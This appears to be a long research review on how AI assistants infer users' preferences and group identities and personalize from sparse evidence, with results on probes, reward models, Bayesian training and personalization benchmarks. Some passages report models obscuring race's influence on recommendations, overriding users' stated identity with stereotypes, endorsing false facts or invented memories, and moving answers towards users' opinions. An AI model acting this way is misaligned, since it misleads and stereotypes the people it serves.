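Some models have failed to do this. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user introduced themselves, then asked for advice over six rounds, for example by mentioning a favourite food and asking what to eat. In some conversations, the foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits users mentioned were stereotypical of one of twelve groups defined by age, gender, race or social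 class, while in others they were neutral. Only some users stated their group in the introduction.

After the introduction, and again after one, three and six rounds, the researchers measured which group the models associated with the user. They used a probe, a simple classifier they had trained to detect this association from a model's internal activity. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests, such as for a story about a festival from the user's culture.

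The probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations when they mentioned stereotypically Asian interests without stating their race, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a festival story featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

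Mentioning miso soup is some evidence about a user's background, so a shift in the model's internal guess isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment had no real users, so it can't show how often such guesses would be right. The probe's 98.8% is the share of conversations it classified this way, not the model's confidence in its guess.

The results are harder to defend for users who had stated their group. All three models largely retained the stated group when the topics were neutral, although the probe's accuracy on age fell to 67% for OLMo by the end. When the topics were stereotypical of another group, the probe indicated the wrong gender for Llama in up to 38.6% of cases. With Gemma, the probe detected the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74%) than the stated group (24% to 39%) for non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Once a user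 has stated their gender, a model should not infer a different one from a few hobbies.

Neplenbroek and colleagues partly corrected this by adjusting the models' internal activity. Pushing it towards the group the user had stated worked well. When users hadn't stated a group, they pushed it towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. It may be easier to make a model follow what a user has told it than to stop it from guessing. The figures are a poor guide to how often current assistants do this, because the three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, and most real conversations don't contain six stereotypical topics in a row.

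*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, measured how such guesses affected recommendations. The researchers sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The simulated users asked which universities to consider or which neighbourhoods to live in. Some stated their race, some mentioned an organization or activity associated with one race, some wrote in an associated dialect, and some gave no sign of their race. The researchers used government statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

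Stating a race had the largest effect on this share. Mentioning an associated organization or activity had a smaller but consistently significant effect, although the user had given no sign of wanting race taken into account. The effect of dialect was minimal and only sometimes significant. But even when requests differed only in dialect, the explanations given to Hispanic users said more about lenient admissions, and those given to Black users said more about part-time work. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the answers tended to obscure its influence.

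Users who stated their race may well have wanted models to consider it, but some models treated their racial group as far more uniform than it is. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was over 50%.

The default recommendations, for users who gave no sign of their race, closely resembled those for white users. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable results. So a developer who forbids all inference about groups should still check which users the default suits.

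### Whether an accurate guess can wrong someone

Many people object to group-based guesses even when the statistics are right. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the term "forbidden base rates" for figures that belong in a Bayesian calculation but that a community considers immoral to use. Communities differ on which figures they forbid. Jussim and colleagues mention that insurers charge young men more than young women because young men have more accidents. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums.

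Philosophers have tried to explain what could be wrong with using a correct figure. In a much-discussed case from 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington to celebrate receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Even if nearly all the Black men in the building were staff, which would have given her guess good statistical support, she would still seem to have wronged him.

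In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that we can wrong someone simply by what we believe about them. She starts from the idea that we care about what others believe of us as well as how they treat us. One of her examples is a waiter who predicts from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly. On her view, this belief can wrong the diner even if the waiter has statistics to support it and serves everyone equally well.

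The wider theory, moral encroachment, starts from the idea that how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is at stake. Someone with a mild dislike of nuts can take a waiter's word that a dish contains none, while someone with a severe allergy should check. Defenders of the theory count moral harms among the stakes. If mistaking a guest for a servant demeans him and adds to a long history of similar mistakes, then a probability high enough to justify a belief with no moral stakes may not justify believing that he is a servant. Sarah Moss, another defender, proposes that when we form beliefs about a person, we should often keep in mind that they may be an exception to the statistics.

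Opponents reply that evidence alone determines what is rational to believe, and that morality governs what we do with the belief. On this view, the woman should have thought Franklin was probably staff and asked him politely. Georgi Gardiner has argued that many of these beliefs already fail ordinary standards of evidence, because a statistic supports only "he is probably staff", but the woman concluded that he was. If so, no special moral standard is needed.

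Jussim and colleagues argue that ignoring an accurate stereotype will make some judgments less accurate when evidence about the individual is incomplete. They accept that fairness may justify this loss of accuracy, but want people to defend it on those grounds instead of claiming that stereotypes are always wrong.

An assistant can avoid part of this dispute by storing a probability instead of saving "user is Asian" as a fact. It can do this without settling whether Franklin's guest had a justified belief. But a probability can still lead to unequal treatment. In the bullet-point example, suppose the assistant personalizes once it is 90% confident. After six cues, it would personalize for the user from the first group, at 94%, but not for the user from the second, at 88%, even though both behaved the same way. The second user could reasonably complain of being judged by what other people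 want.

An assistant that respects this complaint often gives up little accuracy. If it ignores a 60/40 difference between two equally large groups, it loses as much evidence as one brief message provides, which it can usually make up for by observing the user a little longer or asking about the preference. The loss grows with the difference. A 90/10 split has a likelihood ratio of 9 and would be worth between five and six brief messages.

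Differences that large are more plausible for needs than for tastes. The safe dose of a medicine can depend heavily on age, so an assistant that ignored age when discussing doses could do harm. But it can ask for the user's age and explain why it matters, rather than guess it from their hobbies.

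## How prediction improves with each example from a user

A user's own behaviour should gradually outweigh an assistant's initial assumptions, and learning curves measure how quickly this happens. To plot one, researchers give a system a few examples from a user, measure how often it correctly predicts the same user's other choices, and repeat the test with more examples.

### Likes and film ratings

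A well-known early study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), used software to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages they had Liked, and compared its accuracy with that of people who knew them and had rated their personality. The software needed about 10 Likes to match a work colleague, 70 to match a friend, 150 to match a family member and 300 to match a spouse. The first 10 Likes were therefore very informative, while getting from a family member's accuracy to a spouse's took another 150.

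The software could predict traits from those Likes because it had already learned from many thousands of other users which Likes go with which traits. An assistant needs similar training on other users' data to adapt to a new user after a handful of examples.

Recommender systems start with little data about new films as well as new users, which is known as the cold-start problem. Using Netflix data, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) found in *Recommending New Movies* that 10 ratings of a new film predicted what other viewers would think of it better than all the available descriptive information. For a new user, a few direct reactions may likewise be more useful than a profile of age, occupation and so on.

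### Fitting a reward model to one user

Most recent curves come from reward models, which are programs that score how good a response is. Developers train them on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

probability of preferring A = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

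A reward model uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one a user will prefer. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user, while a personalized one gives it different scores for different users.

Training a separate reward model for each user would typically take thousands of comparisons per person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) avoid this in nearly the same way. Both use many people's choices to train a network that rates each response on several qualities. For a new user, they leave the network unchanged and estimate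 only how much weight the user gives each quality. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of its ratings.

Suppose the network rates each answer for brevity and the use of examples. A user chooses a short answer without examples (rated 1 for brevity and 0 for examples) over a long answer with examples (rated 0 and 1). The formula would give this choice a probability of 73% if the user's weights were 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for examples, and 27% if the weights were reversed. The software estimates the weights by finding those that make all the user's choices most probable, so this choice moves its estimate towards the first set.

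A user's choice between two responses can be strong evidence of which one they prefer but weak evidence of why. For example, a user who picks a short answer without examples over a long answer with examples may prefer short answers, or may dislike examples and have no view on length. To tell these apart, the assistant needs another pair, such as a short and a long answer that both contain examples.

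With so few choices, the software also has to avoid extreme estimates. Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights, which has an effect like shrinkage. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead start with a shared set of weights, chosen because it adapts well to new people, and adjust it slightly for each user.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of a list of weights. The model reads the user's earlier choices, describes what the user seems to want in the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores both responses against them.

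### From one pair to fifty

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 131 real users of Chatbot Arena. Given one earlier choice from a user, it correctly predicted which of two answers that user preferred 59.8% of the time. Accuracy was 64.6% with two earlier choices, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The researchers suggest that one choice may be a one-off, two are too few to show a pattern, and three allow a check for consistency.

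A reward model that treated all users alike was right 67.2% of the time. Personalizing after one pair was less accurate than ignoring the user's history, and personalizing after two was probably no better than ignoring it. The number of pairs at which accuracy jumps is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points and other studies found that accuracy rose more gradually.

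The system could also use the histories of similar users, but these helped only when combined with evidence from the user. With the histories of eight similar users alone, its accuracy was 66.9%, about the same as the model for everyone. Adding 16 separate readings of the user's own choices raised accuracy to 75.9%, but doubling the number of similar users to 16 lowered it to 72.6%.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people liked the resulting answers by asking 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The software learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was the usual response from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was tailored to the volunteer, who didn't know that the comparisons had changed. Volunteers chose the tailored answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), so the benefit could be modest or large.

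This experiment tested only one amount of data. To see how the score changes with more data, the researchers simulated users who each had two preferences, such as a liking for concise responses. The system's score rose from 77% after 5 answers to 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. (The paper describes this score as a win rate in one place and as a measure of how well the system ranks responses in another.) A competing method scored 78% after 5 answers and 80% after both 10 and 20, so some systems stop improving even when further answers contain useful information.

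Barreto and colleagues also simulated their users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. With 10 examples, the system predicted new users' choices about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30, and further examples helped only slightly. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. Their knowledge of ordinary tastes would not have helped, because few real people choose answers by features such as the number of adverbs.

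The same paper shows mathematically why a developer should collect data from many people. If the training data come from a fixed number of people, some error can remain no matter how many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the paper's limit on this error is lowest when each comparison comes from a different randomly chosen person. This result applies to learning about users in general, and adapting to one user still requires examples from that user.

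*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system designed to learn more from each user's few choices. The system makes a first estimate of a user's tastes, applies it to a large pool of unrated responses, and trains further on the ones it can predict with high confidence that the user would like or dislike. When each new user supplied 50 comparisons instead of 10, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.0%. The users were simulated from human ratings of real answers. If real users behave similarly, asking each of them for 40 more comparisons would hardly be worth the effort.

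### How much of the accuracy concerns this user

A system may predict 81% of a user's choices after learning very little about that user. Xu and colleagues reached this figure with 12 pairs from each new Chatbot Arena user. But a publicly available reward model with no information about these users was right 76.9% of the time, and a model trained on other Arena users' choices was right 78.1% of the time. Most people prefer a correct, clear answer to a confused one, so a system can predict many choices just by judging which answer is better.

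Even the remaining three points did not come entirely from personalization, because the new system also trained on the unrated responses. An earlier personalized method that used the same kind of reward model but did not train on those responses scored 78.4%. That is 0.3 points more than the model for everyone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this test.

Cai and colleagues found similarly small gains in two other sets of choices by real people. On PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from many countries, personalization raised accuracy for new users from 64.2% to 65.2%. On choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, it raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.6% with 50 pairs per user. Most of the other personalized methods they tested barely improved on a single model for all users, and some did worse.

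Differences in experimental setup can easily obscure such gains. Xu and colleagues used the same Reddit benchmark, but their single model for all users reached only 64.3%, so the two papers' baselines differ by about twice the improvement that Cai and colleagues report. Two systems are comparable only if the same researchers test them on the same choices. The 72.7% in *P-GenRM* and the 81% in *PerSPL* both come from Chatbot Arena, but Zhang and colleagues selected users and prompts to be difficult and open to personal taste, while Xu and colleagues used 38 of the most active users.

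An average can also hide users for whom personalization works badly. For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, one version of Cai and colleagues' system was right only 37.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Each user supplied few conversations to test on, so some of these users probably scored low by chance. But a developer can't assume that an average gain of one point means a small gain for every user.

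### Choosing flights over five rounds

The studies so far compare systems with each other. To find out how much a system could have learned from the same evidence, researchers need a task whose best possible answer they can calculate. Qiu, Sha and colleagues built such a task around booking flights for *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

In each of five rounds, an assistant saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one, then learned which one the simulated user had chosen. There were 624 possible users, each with a different combination of likes and dislikes for the four features. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

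One study compared language models with a "Bayesian assistant", a program that estimates the probability that each of the 624 users is the one making the choices. It starts by treating them all as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. It keeps all the probabilities instead of settling on the most likely user, so later evidence can correct an early mistake.

| Assistant | Accuracy after 1 round | Accuracy after 5 rounds |
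|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |

A single choice by the user raised the Bayesian assistant's accuracy from 33% to 58%, and four more raised it to 81%. Most language models improved little after the first round. Gemma did not improve at all, although its prompt contained enough evidence to more than double its accuracy. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of 5 made a meaningful difference. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. All these models date from 2025 or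 earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but they show that an assistant can have enough evidence about a user and still not use it.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on examples of an assistant recommending flights. One set of examples came from an assistant that always picked the flight the user wanted, and the other came from the Bayesian assistant, which often picked wrongly in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the Bayesian assistant. A likely reason is that nobody could infer the always-correct picks from the evidence available in the early rounds, so a model that copies them learns to be confident too soon. The Bayesian assistant's picks show what is reasonable to conclude from one choice, then from two. The training also improved the models' recommendations of hotels and online shop products, neither of which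 appeared in the training examples.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined what the training had changed inside these models. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The untrained model agreed with the assistant about as often as expected by chance.

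Like Neplenbroek and colleagues, the researchers used probes, here to infer each model's estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity. Both trained models contained such estimates, and those of the Bayesian-trained model were closer to the correct probabilities. Its recommendations were also about as good as its estimates allowed. The other model's internal activity contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers transferred estimates from the Bayesian-trained model into the other model, the other model's recommendations matched the Bayesian assistant's more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained model's did.

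Both trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian assistant did. The Bayesian-trained model's uncertainty followed the correct uncertainty to some extent, with a correlation of .61, compared with .30 for the other trained model. But an assistant that used the Bayesian-trained model's probabilities to decide whether it had reached a confidence threshold would still act too early.

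Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, extended this kind of training to choosing questions. A small Llama model asked a simulated user to compare 10 pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 others. Before training, its recommendation fell on average halfway down the user's ranking of the 40. After the model learned to copy a Bayesian program's questions and written estimates, its recommendation fell about a tenth of the way down. When the model learned to copy only the questions, it gathered useful answers but failed to turn them into a good recommendation. The skill did not carry over to a different kind of task, such as working out a hidden circuit. Qiu and colleagues saw better transfer between flights and hotels, perhaps because those tasks are much more alike.

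### What a language model can guess in advance

The Bayesian assistant in the flight task started with no information about which preferences are common. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like, so it could supply a better starting point. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this on seven datasets of people's choices, including trains, cars, beer and credit cards.

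An open model, Qwen3-32B, answered questions whose answers have a natural unit, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. Its answers were converted into the starting weights of a statistical model, which updated them by Bayes' rule as the person made choices. Before the first choice, predictions from these weights were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than predictions from uninformed weights. The largest gains exaggerate the benefit, because on two datasets the uninformed weights did worse than random guessing.

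The researchers also fitted a statistical model to surveys of different sizes to find how many users it needed to overtake the language model's guess. By a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, it needed between about 6 and 40 users, depending on the dataset. By plain accuracy, it needed at most about 6, except for beer, where it needed about 65. A developer who can survey 50 users will therefore usually do better than one who asks a language model what users want.

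Most of the value came from general knowledge of the task. Adding facts about each person, such as age, income and education, raised accuracy before the first choice on three datasets and lowered it on the other four, though some of the differences were small. The model's predictions seem to reflect travellers' general dislike of delays, but to improve little with the information that a particular traveller is a woman in her forties.

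The head start also faded quickly. On three of the seven datasets, the uninformed start caught up in accuracy after one observed choice. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule worked at least as well as showing the language model the person's choices and asking it to predict the next one, and was up to 18 points more accurate on some datasets.

When the researchers asked the language model for a plausible range as well as a single figure, its ranges were much too narrow. They had to widen them about 16-fold before the statistical model learned from new choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. A range of 20 to 30 francs, for example, would become 160 francs wide. Asking the same question eight times and using the spread of the answers didn't solve the problem, because a model can repeat a wrong guess. A developer who asks a language model what share of users want short answers should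 treat "between 15% and 20%" as a rough starting point that a few real observations can overturn.

### Personality from text and conversation

Some assistants may try to infer a user's personality and then predict preferences from it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) gave three language models transcripts of 555 interviews and compared the models' judgments with the interviewees' answers to a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation was .27. Giving the models longer stretches of an interview made the overall spread of their scores somewhat more realistic but did not improve accuracy on any trait.

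The models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers repeated the test. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of accuracy here, as it is when several human judges share a stereotype. The questionnaire may account for part of the weak result, because it has only two questions per trait and so measures personality imprecisely.

The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4. Its personality judgments had an average correlation of .44 with people's questionnaire scores when it was instructed to draw out information relevant to personality, and .22 when its instructions put more emphasis on natural conversation.

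### Why the curves differ

| Study | Data from the user | Amount | Result | For comparison | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youyou and colleagues | Facebook Likes | 10; 300 | As accurate as a colleague; a spouse | – | Real |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choices between two chatbot answers | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 59.8%; 64.6%; 72.7%; 72.5% | 67.2% with one model for everyone | Real |
| Xu and colleagues | Choices between two chatbot answers | 12 | 81.0% | 78.1% with one model for everyone | Real |
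| Cai and colleagues | Choices between two summaries | 50 | 69.6% | 67.8% with one model for everyone | Real |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Choices between two chatbot answers | 15 | Tailored answer preferred 67% of the time | 50% if tailoring had no effect | Real |
| 555 interviews | Interview transcript | Shorter; longer | Correlation of .27 at most; no gain from length | – | Real |
| Xu and colleagues | Choices between two answers | 10; 50 | 65.5%; 66.0% | 50% by chance | Simulated from human ratings |
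| Xu and colleagues | Choices between two answers | 9 | 95.5% | 89.0% with one model for everyone | Simulated |
| Barreto and colleagues | Choices between two answers | 10 | About 70% | 50% by chance | Simulated |
| Qiu and colleagues, Bayesian assistant | Choices among three flights | 1; 5 | 58%; 81% | 33% by chance | Simulated |
| Li and colleagues | Choices between two films | 10 | Recommended film a tenth of the way down the user's ranking | Halfway down before training | Simulated |

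Depending on the row of the table, a system learns most of what it can from three examples, needs thirty to do so, or learns hardly anything from a whole interview. Much of this variation comes from how many possibilities the system has to consider. The Bayesian assistant starts with a list of 624 possible users, and only four features matter. If every choice ruled out two-thirds of the remaining users, it would take six choices to identify the right one, and the assistant can make good recommendations well before then. No such list exists for a real person's tastes in answers, which may depend on tone, structure, humour, the subject of the question and much else. Five choices can show whether someone prefers cheap or fast flights while leaving most of these other preferences unknown.

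Examples also differ in how directly they show what the user wants, so three preference pairs in *P-GenRM* can't be equated with three messages from an afternoon. In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so the task can't explain why the user preferred one of them, whereas a message may be short because of the task. A system can learn even more from each comparison if it chooses which ones to show. With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same performance with 15 comparisons whose outcomes the system was unsure of as with more than 40 random ones.

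Simulated users also tend to be too consistent. The flight customers always choose the flight that best fits their preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' users never misjudge how many adverbs a text contains. Real people hesitate, skim and change their minds. In Xu and colleagues' tests, accuracy for new users was 95.5% when software generated all the choices, but between 70% and 81% for real people. When they reversed a random fifth of the labels in a similar test with only simulated users, overall accuracy was about 85%, compared with 96% in the main test.

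Inconsistency in a user's choices also limits how accurate predictions can become, however much data the system has. Suppose a user prefers short answers but, for passing reasons, picks the short one only 80% of the time. Given the same choice twice, this user would pick the same answer 68% of the time. A system that knew the preference with certainty, but not the passing reasons, could never predict more than 80% of the choices. Its accuracy would level off there, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it had failed to learn what the user wants.

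## Tests of assistants that personalize on weak evidence

Researchers have begun to test whether assistants avoid personalizing when they have little evidence, mostly using simulated users. Learning curves don't measure this, only how well a system can predict a user's choices. The tests have found three failures. The assistant may infer a preference the user doesn't have. It may apply a real preference where it is irrelevant, such as by omitting a safety warning because the user likes short answers. Or it may keep acting on a preference the user no longer has.

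### What people want when a preference is uncertain

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2026), Dey, Das and colleagues at Meta and the University of Southern California asked people how an assistant should respond as evidence about a preference changes. They called a preference established if the user had stated it and not contradicted it, uncertain if the user had only hinted at it or been ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence had superseded it. In their example, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions trying bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things.

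The researchers took 500 conversation excerpts in five languages and had three annotators per excerpt choose between responses that used different strategies.

| Strategy people preferred | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
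| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledge a change and adapt | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators rarely wanted the assistant to act on an uncertain preference, but they had no clear favourite among the alternatives. Offering options was about as popular as asking, so an assistant can often allow for the uncertainty without delaying the user. The annotators were judging fictional conversations, so they may have been more patient with questions than someone waiting for an answer.

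### Recognizing a fitting response and writing one

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and four small open models, on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. In one test, the models chose from four responses, two of which used a strategy that people found acceptable in that situation. In the other test, the models wrote their own responses, and a panel of language models identified the main strategy in each.

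| Average across eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a fitting response | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Wrote a fitting response | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote a response that mainly acted on the earlier preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

When a preference was uncertain, the models acted on it in 59% of responses. GPT-5.4 did best, but wrote a fitting response only 62% of the time for uncertain preferences and 68% for revised ones.

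Choosing a response is easier than writing one, since random guessing would be right half the time. But the models could also write fitting responses when the researchers told them which strategy to use, and they followed it on 95% of turns. Their main failure was in selecting that strategy without help.

Some of the 59% also contained a question or a set of options. An assistant that makes a provisional attempt and then asks for more information, as OpenAI's rule recommends, could therefore count as failing. When Dey and colleagues gave a response credit for any fitting element, the share of acceptable responses to uncertain preferences rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, so about half still did nothing to deal with the uncertainty.

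The researchers tried five remedies that required no training: explaining the strategies, labelling each preference with its state, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving worked examples, and picking the best of five responses. None helped consistently; worked examples, for instance, raised the share of fitting responses by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The prompts tended to make models more cautious, even where people wanted them to act.

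The labels had almost no effect, so marking a preference "uncertain" in memory may not stop a model from acting on it.

Probes of the four open models' internal activity identified the state of the preference 80.5% of the time (33% by chance) and the strategy the model was about to use 70% of the time (20% by chance). But the two signals were almost unrelated. The models may have behaved as they did because they represented the uncertainty but didn't use it to choose a strategy.

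Training that targeted this link worked better. Ordinary training that rewarded good responses raised the average share of responses that used a suitable strategy from 48.0% to 55.5%. The researchers then added a reward for strategies that matched people's choices in each state, using a probe to read the strategy from the model's activity as it began to respond. This raised the share to 65.5% and cut the drop in acceptability between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of user from 7.5 to 5.0 points, though a simulated user judged acceptability.

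### Personalizing in a first conversation

The assistant in the Meta study had a user history. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested the cold start, where the model starts without one and has to ask about preferences. Simulated users asked questions in mathematics, science and social reasoning, and had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain.

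Each model answered in three conditions: with the question alone, after a conversation of up to five turns in which it could ask about preferences, and with the user's full preferences supplied. A language model graded how well each answer fitted those preferences. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved by asking:

score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic answer)/(fit with full knowledge − fit of generic answer)

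A score of 0 means the personalized answer was as good as the generic one, and 100 means it was as good as an answer written with full knowledge. A negative score means it was worse than the generic one.

The paper's abstract reports that 29.0% of attempts to personalize did worse than a generic response. Each attempt is a combination of a model and a task, averaged over 1,000 scenarios, and 61 of the 210 combinations did worse. The share of individual answers that got worse could be higher or lower. In 23 of the 61 combinations, the loss was more than a tenth of the possible gain. The best of the 210 scores was 40, so no model came close to what it could have done with full knowledge.

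The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to fit the user better, with a correlation of .445, but this doesn't prove that extra questions would have helped. When the researchers fixed the number at two, four or eight, more questions improved the fit on social reasoning but worsened it on mathematics and science. The quality of the questions seems to matter too. Each additional question was associated with about four times as much improvement for Google's Gemini models as for Anthropic's Claude models.

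The models were less accurate when they personalized, even with correct information about the user. They answered 65.2% of questions correctly without personalizing, 61.8% when given the user's full preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Some preferences make a problem harder to solve, such as a beginner's need for an explanation without advanced calculus. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may lose less accuracy.

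### Wrong conclusions from real conversations

Simulated users usually reveal their preferences more clearly than real ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared conversations from both groups. They had a language model list the lasting facts and preferences it found in each user's conversations, and asked three people to check 1,983 of these entries against the evidence. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the entries problematic when the conversations were real.

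The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 doubtful entries by cause. In 53.9% of cases, the model that wrote the entry had inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Writing "prefers short answers" after three brief messages would be the same kind of overgeneralization. In another 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, it recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own.

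These errors were often easy to repair. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgments caught 93% of problematic entries, although about four in ten of the entries it flagged were fine. When the researchers sent flagged entries back to the language model for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test of 250 entries. For example, a revision could replace "is learning French" with the less useful but true "once asked for a translation into French".

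Models also have trouble telling when a preference applies. In *CUPID*, simulated users expressed preferences through feedback in eight earlier sessions, and some wanted opposite things depending on whom they were working with. Ten models then inferred what the user would want in a new session. For every model, less than half of what it inferred matched the user's preference, and no model identified more than 65% of what the user wanted. These models were also from 2025 or earlier.

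### Correct beliefs used in the wrong place

Even an accurate belief about a user can make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the question. Two benchmarks measure this by comparing a model's answers with and without information about the user. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) added four memory systems to each of six models and asked 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users. For PRISK, the test in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved conversations, or both.

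| Test | Failure | What the researchers measured | Loss with personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP-Bench | Irrelevance | Whether answers brought in personal details without need | 26.2% to 61.1% across all three failures |
| | Sycophancy | Whether answers endorsed false facts, invented memories or the user's side in a dilemma | |
| | Repetition | How similar the answers to different questions were | |
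| PRISK | Irrelevant personalization | Whether answers mentioned or relied on irrelevant traits | 45.9 points on average |
| | Narrowing | How many of the options useful to this user the answer included | 41.7 points on average |
| | Sycophancy | How far answers moved towards the user's opinions | 61.7 points on average |

The OP-Bench losses are relative to each model's score without memory, while the PRISK losses are differences in points on a 100-point scale. On OP-Bench questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with a more elaborate memory system. The score without memory is so high because a model with no information about a user can hardly mention an irrelevant fact about them. The drop reflects how often the model misused information about the user, but it doesn't account for any benefit that memory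 brought elsewhere.

The memory systems caused part of the problem by retrieving entries even when no stored entry was relevant to the question. The models then gave each word of retrieved memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) traces the effect to individual words. For example, if memory records that a user enjoys a lively home full of guests, and the user asks what to buy for a moody cat, words such as "reunion" become much more likely to appear in the answer.

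In PRISK, retrieved conversations alone caused almost no irrelevant personalization, while profiles caused a great deal. A likely reason is that the system checked whether a question called for retrieval but added the profile to every prompt. A developer could apply the same check to inferred preferences instead of adding them all to every prompt.

Asking a model to consider whether it needs the personal information fixes only some of this, because leaving out an irrelevant remark is easier than restoring options the model never considered. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalization from 15.6 to 91.0. But the share of useful options in its answers rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no information about the user.

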